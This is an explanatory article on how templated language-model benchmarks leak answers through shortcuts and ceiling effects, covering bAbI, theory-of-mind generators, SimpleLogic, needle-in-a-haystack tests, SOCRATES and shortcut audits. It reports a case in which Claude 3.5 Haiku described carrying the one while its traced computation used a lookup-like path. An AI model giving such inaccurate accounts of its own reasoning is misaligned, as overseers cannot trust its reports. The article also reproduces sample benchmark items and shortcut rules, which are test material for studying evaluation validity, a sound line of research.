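# Shortcut Solutions and Ceiling Effects in Templated Benchmarks for Language Models

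## What a templated benchmark is and what its score is meant to show

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of test questions and a method for scoring the answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and customers read the scores as measures of general skills such as arithmetic or logical reasoning. Some benchmarks consist entirely of questions written by hand, but in a templated benchmark, a program writes the questions by filling the gaps in a fixed text pattern with names, numbers or objects, and computes the correct answers.

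Generating test items by machine is now common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to enlarge the test, a category that includes more than templated items. The danger is that when a rule generates the questions, a model may be able to answer them with a rule too, and that rule can be far simpler than the skill the benchmark is named after.

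### The parts, in one small example

Since 1985, psychologists have tested children's understanding of other people's beliefs with a short scene. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Most children under three choose the box, where the marble really is. They still lack what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to recognise that other people's mental states can differ from one's own. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that generates thousands of stories based on this scene.

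A cut-down program of the same kind is enough to show how the parts fit together. Its template reads:

*PERSON sees the OBJECT in the FIRST CONTAINER. PERSON leaves the room. OTHER PERSON moves the OBJECT to the SECOND CONTAINER.*

The capitalised words are slots. A sampler draws a value for each slot from a list, so one item might concern Nora, a coin, a drawer and a bag. The sampler also picks the closing question, which is "Where does Nora think the coin is?" in 90% of items and "Where is the coin really?" in the other 10%. An answer function then computes the correct reply from the sampled values rather than the text. The reply is the first container for a question about what Nora thinks and the second for a question about where the coin is. The template, sampler and answer function together make up the generator. Items are variants of one another if they come from the same template or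 differ by a small edit.

The verifier is the program that determines whether a model's output is correct. Here it checks whether the output names the right container, and the score is the share of items that pass. Designers who also want to train systems on the task use the generator to produce separate training and test sets. The target skill is the capability the score is meant to measure, which here is keeping track of who saw what and using that to answer.

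The generator can produce 1,368,000 different items from twenty names, twenty objects and ten containers. They all have the same plot, in which somebody sees an object, leaves, and is away when it is moved.

### The bAbI tasks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) set the pattern for templated benchmarks with the bAbI tasks, twenty sets of generated questions from Facebook's AI laboratory. Each set covers one skill, such as chaining two facts, counting, handling negation or finding a path. The idea came from software testing, where programmers check each small function separately so that a failure can be traced to one function.

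The questions come from a simulated world much like an old text adventure game. Characters walk between locations, pick things up and put them down, under constraints that keep the story coherent (nobody can pick up an object that someone else is holding). The simulation produces bare commands such as "joe get football", and a small grammar turns them into English, replacing "get" with "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". The simulator stores the position of every person and object, so it can look up the true answer to "Where is the football?" The vocabulary is only about 150 words, and each task typically has four characters, six locations and three objects. In their experiments, Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions per task for training and 1,000 for testing, with a pass mark of 95% that they called arbitrary.

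They claimed that a system that fails one of the tasks will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but that passing all twenty does not necessarily mean a system is close to full reasoning. They said its builders should still show that it works on real data.

Models soon scored high on the bAbI tasks. The best system in the original experiments, a neural network with a memory for earlier sentences, averaged 93% when its training data marked which sentences mattered. A standard recurrent network that learned from answers alone averaged 49%. In 2018, Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote that existing models failed only one or two of the twenty tasks. Researchers have since used the tasks to build harder tests. BABILong, one of the tests in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025), buries the few sentences of a bAbI story in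 long stretches of irrelevant text.

### Why researchers keep building generators

The main attraction of bAbI was, and still is, control. Designers of a generator decide what every item contains, so they can vary one feature while holding the rest constant. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) extended this approach to a library of more than 100 generators with adjustable settings. Some settings change difficulty (the number of nodes in a graph, the length of a word), some change structure (the depth of a proof), and some change only the presentation, such as variable names. Between the easy and hard configurations, the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, fell by 33.8% on graph problems and by 71.9% on code. A score from a generator therefore describes a model at one setting and means little unless that setting is reported.

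Templates are also used because their answers can be marked exactly. *ReSyn* (2026) pairs each question with a verifier instead of a reference answer, which suits problems with many valid solutions. For example, a program can check a proposed route through a maze step by step, and the same program works for every maze the generator draws.

A generator can also produce new questions at any time. This helps because public test questions tend to end up in training data, after which a model may simply recite the answers. Stojanovski and colleagues overstate the benefit when they argue that it eliminates concerns about memorisation. As Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?*, models can learn the form and structure of questions as well as their exact values. New names and containers stop a model from reciting the answer to an old item about Nora, but not from using a rule that holds for every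 story the template can produce.

### Terms for training and testing

Unlimited items with automatic marking are also convenient for training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model for outputs of its own that the verifier accepts, so nobody needs to write out solutions.

A model trained with RLVR often writes a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before its final answer. The verifier may ignore this reasoning. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for a correct final answer and for the right output format, so a correct answer earned the same reward whatever reasoning preceded it.

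In-distribution test items come from the same generator as the training items, and out-of-distribution items come from a different source. Transfer is improvement on tasks other than those used in training. The original bAbI test sets were all in-distribution, and Weston and colleagues explicitly left transfer for later work. The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution items is less clear for models trained on much of the web, because a story from a new generator can still resemble their training text in form. Books and websites discuss the Sally–Anne test at length, as *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) notes, and many reasoning tasks for children are now straightforward for leading models.

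Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at an item succeeds. It is a probability because models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can answer the same item correctly once and wrongly the next time. The average pass@1 over all items is ordinary accuracy.

### From the score to the skill

Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark result supports a claim, starting with a phenomenon of interest, then a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and finally a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for the claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school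 mathematics, but ask for more clarity when the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that people interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described another person, and so infer a range of related abilities. According to Fodor, a high score supports such an inference only if there is reason to believe that it predicts performance on related real-world tasks.

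*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning or knowledge, often agreed with one another no more closely than with benchmarks under a different label. This suggests that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark carries little information about reasoning in particular. It does not prove that any particular benchmark measures the wrong thing, since a better model may be better at everything.

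For a templated benchmark one can write down exactly what the score measures. Let *x* be the text of an item, *y* its correct answer, and *h* whatever procedure a model uses to get from text to answer. The score is an estimate of

P(*h*(*x*) = *y*), where the generator supplies *x* and *y*.

This expression does not include the target skill. Two procedures that agree on every item the generator can produce will get the same score, no matter how differently they behave on other inputs.

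Two crude rules for the Nora stories make the point concrete:

| Question | Share of items | Correct answer | "Name the first container" | "First container if the question contains 'think', otherwise the last" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Nora think the coin is? | 90% | first | right | right |
| Where is the coin really? | 10% | second | wrong | right |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **100%** |

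Neither rule depends on who saw what. If we deleted the sentence in which Nora leaves, both rules would still answer that she thinks the coin is in the drawer, although she has just watched it go into the bag. The generator never produces that story, so neither rule loses points for the error. A researcher who saw a model's score rise from 90% to 100% might well report that the model had become better at understanding beliefs, when it had only learned to look for one word in the question.

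Rules like these are shortcuts, meaning they give correct answers on a benchmark's items without using the target skill. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight theory-of-mind datasets they examined. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a memory network on bAbI passages paired with randomly assigned questions, so only the passage could help it answer. The network still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, and it scored 100% on the task about characters' motives, the same as with the real questions. A perfect score on that task is therefore no evidence that a system read the question, though the result does not show that systems given the real question ignore it.

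What counts as a shortcut depends on how broadly the designers define the target skill. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), a fixed vocabulary of verbs and their effects already encodes an algorithm for updating the state of the story. A program that correctly recorded who was in the room at each step would need only a few lines of bookkeeping, and one can reasonably doubt that this amounts to theory of mind. The score doesn't show which skill the designers intended to test. If they wanted only the bookkeeping, the program has the target skill and the two rules above still lack it, but if they wanted something richer, all three procedures are shortcuts.

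The inference can also fail without a shortcut, when the items are too easy. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show differences in skill. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models score near the maximum and the gaps between them fall within statistical noise. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cautions that models can saturate a benchmark without having grasped the relevant skill.

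bAbI shows how much a ceiling can hide. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, compared small networks designed for bAbI with general language models that had first trained on large amounts of text. Both kinds scored above 99% on the original tasks. The researchers then rebuilt the generator so that test questions combined skills which the training questions had covered only separately. A model might have to follow an object from room to room and also work out whom "he" refers to, after practising each on its own. The general models lost 30 to 50% of their accuracy and the specialised networks lost 50 to 80%. Prior training on large amounts of text had made a substantial difference all along, one that also appears plainly on SQuAD, a reading test with questions written by people, and the original bAbI scores gave no sign of it.

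## How a template gives its answer away

The crude rules for the Nora stories worked because Nora left the room in every story the sampler generated, and nine times out of ten the question was about her beliefs. A leak is a regularity like this that a shortcut can exploit. Published benchmarks leak in four main ways. The sampling can tie the answer to something as simple as a count. The question can share its wording with the sentence that holds the answer. The model may have seen the answer in training alongside a name in the question. Some templates also have a plot so rigid, or so few possible answers, that the model has little to work out. A careless verifier can also accept wrong outputs, but that is a fault in the marking rather than the questions.

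### Counts that predict the answer

The classic demonstration is now history. It dates from 2022 and concerns BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that is tiny by today's standards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a generator of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. A puzzle consists of facts, rules and a query, all in the same stiff phrasing:

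*Alice is kind. Alice is tired. Kind and tired, gloomy. Gloomy, quiet. Query: Alice is quiet.*

In this example, kind and tired imply gloomy, and gloomy implies quiet, so the answer is True. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and a solution of at most six steps. The answer function applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the query is then on the list, the answer is True.

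Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve every puzzle of up to *n* − 2 steps with the right parameters, and they built one by hand that scored 100%. They wanted to know whether training would find such parameters.

They sampled puzzles in two ways. "Rule-Priority" draws facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. "Label-Priority" goes in the other direction: it first decides at random which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every puzzle in the space, and the correct procedure for solving them is the same. With 80,000 puzzles per depth from each method, the researchers trained one BERT on each set. Its accuracy (in %) depended heavily on which sampler wrote the test:

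| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

These are True-or-False questions, so 57.3% is poor. The last row is the strangest, because accuracy is lowest at two steps and then rises as the puzzles get deeper. A model that reasoned correctly but ran out of steps would get less accurate with depth. Training on both sets together didn't fix the problem. BERT again scored near 100% on the mixture, but when the researchers adjusted Label-Priority to produce more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step puzzles dropped to 55.2%.

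Part of the explanation is that BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer. The answer is True for 49.9% of Rule-Priority puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Adding a rule can create a new proof but can't undo an existing one, so the more rules a puzzle has, the more likely it is that any given adjective follows from them.

To check whether BERT used the count, Zhang and colleagues removed puzzles until True and False were equally common at every count up to 80. The BERT trained on the original Rule-Priority puzzles scored 88.3% on the balanced six-step puzzles, down from 95.5% on the original ones. A BERT trained on balanced puzzles did better on Label-Priority, scoring 68.1% at six steps, compared with 57.3% for the BERT trained on the original puzzles. Balancing the puzzles helped, but most of the gap remained, which suggests that BERT was using other cues as well.

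The researchers argue that nobody can remove all such cues. The point about extra rules holds for logic in general, so the number of rules should predict the answer in any dataset that nobody has deliberately arranged to prevent it. They confirmed this for both samplers and for uniform sampling. They also note that the number of facts predicts the answer in the same way, while the average length of the rules predicts it in the opposite direction, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Cues can also combine, and some combinations may be too complicated for a person to think of.

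The final part of the argument concerns cost, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a share *p* of the puzzles with some feature have the answer True, where *p* is above one half. Balancing them means keeping only as many True puzzles as there are False ones, which leaves 2(1 − *p*) of the total. The generator must therefore produce

*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many puzzles as the designer wants to keep. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are True and *k* is about 5.5. If the average rule length also falls between 2.65 and 2.75, the share rises to 97.5% and *k* to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the figures are 99.1% and 55.6. These are lower bounds, because other combinations may be more lopsided still.

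Generating extra candidates is less of a problem for a test than for a training set. At *k* = 55.6, a test of 1,000 puzzles needs about 56,000 candidates. Zhang and colleagues' generator produced 5.6 million in 20 hours, so this would take about twelve minutes. The lasting difficulty is that designers can balance only the features they have thought of. It is plausible, but unproven, that they will always miss some. Even if they do, a model trained on such puzzles might still learn to reason, but a near-perfect in-distribution score would be weak evidence that it had.

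More recent models pick up cues just as readily. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tests a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words. The researchers planted a cue to the answer in the passages of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. After training with the cue, the model scored close to 100% when the cue pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no cue, and almost 0% when it pointed to a wrong one. The same kind of model trained without the cue scored a little over 60% in all three conditions. The experiment shows how completely a model can come to depend on a cue, but not how often such cues occur in ordinary benchmarks, because the researchers planted this one.

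### Words shared by the question and the evidence

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model answers a question about one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long, irrelevant text, the haystack. Designers can make the haystack as long as they like and put the needle at any depth, so the test became a standard way to check whether models use all of a long input.

In the default version, the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" The needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" and recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain that this is easy because the answer comes right after words that the question repeats, so a model can find the matching phrase and copy what follows. Language models learn this kind of copying early and well, using circuits known as induction heads. By 2024, several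 open models had near-perfect scores on the test.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles and questions with almost no words in common. One needle says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Harder questions need a second piece of knowledge. If the needle says that Stuart has been vegan for years, an easier question is about fish, and a harder one is about brandade, a dish made with salt cod.

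GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the original experiments, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most of the others lost more than half of their short-text score. Besides removing the matching words, NoLiMa adds a step of general knowledge, but models that lacked that knowledge would fail on short texts too. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) ran the original items on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on, and accuracy fell from 94.7% at 250 tokens to 45.6% at 32,000. The model evidently had the general knowledge and could link it to the question, but had trouble finding the relevant sentence in longer texts.

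Modarressi and colleagues also put the matching words back into the questions. At 32,000 tokens, a model that answered 25.9% of the harder questions correctly answered 98.5% of those that used the needle's own wording. Its score on the harder questions rose to 87.2% when they came with four names to choose from, including the correct one. Guessing among four names would score only 25%, so having fewer answers to choose from can't explain most of the rise. More likely, the names gave the model something to search for.

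The picture for newer models is mixed. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested models on NoLiMa items in haystacks of up to a million characters, or more than 200,000 tokens. With instructions to give only the answer, some of them scored as follows (in %):

| Model | Easier questions, 10,000 characters | Easier, 1 million | Harder questions, 10,000 characters | Harder, 1 million |
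|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 68.75 | 81.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 50 | 62.5 | 25 |

Each score is based on 16 cases, so one answer changes it by 6.25 points, and the apparent improvement of Gemini 3 Flash with length is a difference of two answers. The needles are also all about diet, a small part of the original benchmark. Still, GPT-5 got 15 of the 16 hardest cases right, so it clearly doesn't need matching words to find a needle of this kind. Small models score much lower. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the unmodified Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

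It is easy to reintroduce matching words when writing a new test. Banerjee and colleagues also wrote a haystack test in which each question requires two planted facts, or needles. One question asks which smart wearable a company based in Mumbai launched. The first needle says that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and the second says that the company is based in Mumbai. The model has to combine the two sentences, but the question contains most of the words it needs to find them. Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% on this test at every length, while its scores on the harder NoLiMa questions ranged from 56% to 94%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to the distractor sentences, whose vocabulary is so different from the needles' that the needles are easy to isolate.

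### Associations from training

Balanced counts and careful wording don't help if the model can produce the answer from memory. This is a particular problem for questions that chain two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to work out that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But many web pages mention both Scarlett Johansson and the United States, and a model that has only learned to associate them will give the right answer without using the year.

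Researchers care about the difference because they want to know whether models can do latent reasoning, combining facts internally without writing down the intermediate step. To test this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). The models they tested are now old, but their method remains one of the most thorough attempts to prevent this leak.

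The researchers started from pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and wrote the questions as unfinished sentences from handmade templates. Most companies keep their training data secret, so they searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. They removed every question whose first and last items, under any of their known names, appeared together in a document. This left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidate questions.

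A second filter depends on the model under test. A model might output "United States" only because that is a common way to finish a sentence about the Olympics. The researchers therefore gave each model the same sentence with "the person" in place of the name, and dropped the question for any model that still answered correctly. They also discarded cases in which the model wrote out the intermediate step or listed several candidate answers.

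The score, which they call latent composability, covers only the questions for which a model knows both facts separately:

latent composability = (both single facts and the combined question right) / (both single facts right)

Without writing out their reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6% on Yang and colleagues' filtered test set. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so it had the facts and could combine them in writing. Scores were about three times as high on an unfiltered comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types. Yang and colleagues also found that, for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset about celebrities, the first and last items occurred together in a public training corpus.

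Scores differed greatly by type of intermediate step, which the overall figure of about 8% does not show. When the intermediate step was a country (as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. By the dataset's counts, 6,975 of the 7,232 questions go through a year and only 166 through a country, so the overall score almost entirely reflects the year questions. This imbalance is partly due to the filter, which removes most questions of the types whose first and last items often appear together.

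The country questions could still have kept some of the leak, since a list of public documents can't cover all of a model's training text. Yang and colleagues repeated the check with Google Search, and the scores stayed high. They also examined OLMo 7B, an open model whose entire training text is available, so they didn't have to guess what it contained. Of 110 combined questions for which OLMo recalled both separate facts at some point in training, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases it had learned the separate facts first, which indicates a real but very small amount of latent reasoning.

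The ability does not look much more robust in later work. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt supplies every fact, so models don't need to recall anything from training. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years yields 33.3%, and no model reliably beat that, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Transformers of that size (the standard design for language models) reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The result shows that the ability comes late in training, but not that it never comes, because these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

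There is also some evidence on where two-step reasoning fails. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate item correctly and then fail to use it in their later layers. Success is harder to interpret because it may come from a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a solution in a one-layer network that looks like two-step reasoning from the outside, but the paper classifies it as a shortcut. SOCRATES rules out two specific shortcuts, but a model that passes may still be using a different one.

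### Fixed plots and few answers

Each Nora story mentions only two containers from a list of ten, so picking one of the two at random scores 50%, compared with 10% for guessing from the full list. The fixed order of events also helps predict the answer, which is how "name the first container" reached 90%.

How impressive a score looks depends on which of these figures one treats as the floor. A common correction for guessing rescales a score *s* against a floor *c*:

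corrected score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With a floor of 10%, a score of 90% becomes 89%, and with a floor of 50% it becomes 80%. If the best rule that ignores the question also scores 90%, using that as the floor reduces the score to zero. The formula's accuracy depends on how well the designer knows the available rules.

Removing one shortcut can also leave another in place. If the sampler produced the two kinds of question equally often, the rule "name the first container" would drop to 50%, but the rule based on the word "think" would still score 100%, because Nora would still always be away when the coin moves.

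Designers of published tests have tried to avoid questions with few possible answers. Yang and colleagues avoided relations such as a person's blood type, which has too few possible values, and left out comparison questions because a guess is right half the time.

The order of the matching words and the answer can also help a model, but this is harder to notice. In the San Francisco needle, the answer always follows the matching words, so a model only has to copy forwards. An and colleagues tested both directions. In the forward test, the model gets an ID and must return the label or description that follows it in a database. In the backward test, it gets a line of code and must return the name of the function, which comes before that line. All eight models did better on the forward test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.6% forwards and 66.1% backwards. LongAlign-7B, from a family of models with near-perfect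 scores on the ordinary needle test, scored 55.0% and 39.3%. The two tests also use different kinds of text, so order may not explain the whole gap. NoLiMa varies the order within the same kind of text. One needle has a message from Yuki that mentions lactose intolerance, and the inverted version puts the name at the end.

### When a cheap rule is part of the skill

Suppose the designer of the Nora stories changes the plot so that in half of the belief questions she stays and watches the move. The "think" rule gets those questions wrong, and its score falls to 55%. A slightly longer rule restores the score to 100%: name the first container if the question contains "think" and the story contains "leaves", and otherwise name the last. This rule is still simple, but it is no longer obviously a shortcut, because it depends on whether Nora was in the room, which determines where she thinks the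 coin is. It fails only if she leaves after the coin has moved or comes back in time to see it move.

Ease of use alone is therefore a poor test of whether a rule is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues say it depends on the task. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a review is favourable, it should learn that "happy" tends to go with praise. In logic it should not use correlations at all, because the rules of inference never do. Even a natural correlation is not good enough, as their own example shows. The link between the number of rules and the answer comes from logic, not from a badly designed sampler, yet a puzzle with 80 rules can still leave its query unproved. A better test is whether the rule still gives right answers when the generator's proportions change but the task stays the same. Counting the rules fails this test, as BERT's scores on the other sampler showed.

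In arithmetic, a simple rule can be a legitimate solution. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, with entries for sums such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", alongside features that do the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. If the target skill is adding two-digit numbers, a table that works for all such sums is as legitimate as the multiplication tables children memorize. It would be a shortcut only if the test were supposed to measure the carrying procedure.

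Matching words is also a useful ability. Somebody who needs the termination clause of a long contract will search for "termination". The San Francisco test is a fair measure of that ability, but it is misleading when a company cites it as proof that a model understands long documents, where the relevant passage may use none of the reader's words.

Memorised associations are more of a liability, even when the answers are right. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised the answer to a combined question won't change it when someone edits one of the underlying facts. Suppose engineers corrected an actress's birth year in a model and then asked who hosted the Olympics in the year she was born. A model that combined the two facts would name a different host, while one that had memorised the pairing would still give the old answer.

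## How to find out whether a shortcut exists and whether a model uses it

A shortcut is a property of the test, so finding one does not show that a model uses it. That takes a separate experiment on the model. A benchmark can contain a shortcut for years without any model using it, and a model can depend on a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The existence of a shortcut is easy to confuse with its use, because a researcher who finds a one-line rule that beats the best models will naturally suspect that the models follow it.

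### Hiding part of the item

The oldest check is to hide something the task requires and measure how much of the score remains. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline. Kaushik and Lipton ran one by giving their network bAbI passages with the wrong questions. Other early examples come from natural language inference, where a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence still scored much higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

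*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to benchmarks about images and videos. Designers of these benchmarks often run a "blind" test, in which a model gets the text without the image or video. This shows what the model can already answer, but not what it could learn from regularities in the test. To measure this, the researchers split the test questions into five parts, trained a small language model (Qwen2-7B) on the text and answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth. They rotated the parts until every question had a score from a model that had not been trained on it.

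| Benchmark | Template-based | Blind score before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | yes | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | yes | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | no | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | no | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | no | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The patterns a model could learn are easy to see. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer to the camera, "books" appears 64 times and is correct 60 times, while "bookcase" appears 42 times and is never correct.

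An ordinary blind test would have missed much of this. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar. The blind test misleads in a different way on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, but training on the text brought no improvement. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from its original training rather than patterns in the test.

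A benchmark can still contain a shortcut when a baseline that hides part of the input scores no better than chance. In the original Nora stories, a model that sees only the question has to guess among ten containers and scores 10%, but a rule that uses the word "think" from the question and the order of the containers from the story scores 100%. A baseline that hides either of these cannot reveal the rule.

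In a multiple-choice test, one can show the model only the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It chose correctly 51% of the time without the question or image on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options per question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge. Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when asked to choose from the options alone.

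Some of the cues are obvious. In a biology question about which cell components bacteria lack, the right option lists six components and every other option lists three. In a question about entropy, nine options carry the unit J/K and the right one is 0 with no unit. Machine-written wrong options seem to make the right one easier to guess from the options alone. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. After correction for guessing, the choice-only score is 19% on the original MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro, though some of the questions changed too.

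Filtering a test to remove shortcuts can leave some in place. GoldenSwag is a subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, selected partly because models did worse on it when they saw only the options. After training, a model that saw only the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Templated tests can also let a model answer from the options alone if the generator draws wrong options from a different list than right ones.

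A cruder probe uses no language model. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks, mostly from counts of single words and adjacent word pairs. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the correction for guessing, with chance agreement as the floor. On nine of the benchmarks, kappa exceeded 0.2, their threshold for a detectable link between the words and the answers. It exceeded 0.6 on SpaceNLI, a test of spatial inference, even though the method does no spatial reasoning. But word counts have trouble capturing rules about the order of events, the kind of rule that a fixed plot is likely to create.

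### Asking a language model to propose rules

Zhong and colleagues found a simple way to search for such rules. They draw a small seed set of questions with answers, balanced across kinds of question and correct answers, and ask a language model to list rules that might predict the answers. They then write each rule as a few lines of code with no learning in it, and run it on a separate set of questions. A rule *h* counts as a plausible shortcut if

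*A*(*h*) − *A*₀ ≥ 0.2

where *A*(*h*) is its accuracy and *A*₀ is the score from random guessing or from always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. The gap must also be statistically significant at the 5% level. They repeat the whole search three times.

A separate check looks for cues in the wording. For a surface feature *Z*, such as the length of an option, and a label *Y* that records whether the option is correct, the score is

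*I*(*Z*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about whether the option is correct, and *I*(*Z*; *Y*), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if knowing the feature doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all and 1 if it removes it entirely. Zhong and colleagues average the score over all their features and flag a dataset if the average is 0.15 or above. They flag a dataset if it fails either check.

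The wording check is much more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the longest of four options is correct in 60% of questions. A rule that picks the longest option would beat chance by 35 points, far above the threshold for rules. But the normalised mutual information for this feature is only about 0.18, and averaging it with one useless feature gives 0.09, which passes the wording check. The audit would then catch the shortcut only if the language model generated a rule based on option length.

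Zhong and colleagues audited eight theory-of-mind datasets and flagged four. These are the main rules they report:

| Dataset | Rule | Questions it covers | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost person left | all | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only room in the story, or the most prominent one | "which room" questions (58%) | 98% |
| ExploreToM | Name the container mentioned last | container questions (42%) | 72% |
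| ToMi | Name the last container | those with "really" or "now" | 100% |
| ToMi | Name the first container | those with "beginning" | 98% |
| FANToM | Answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the short context | "Does this person know …?" | 85% |
| FANToM | Reject the option that contains "does not provide" | factual questions with two options | 100% |

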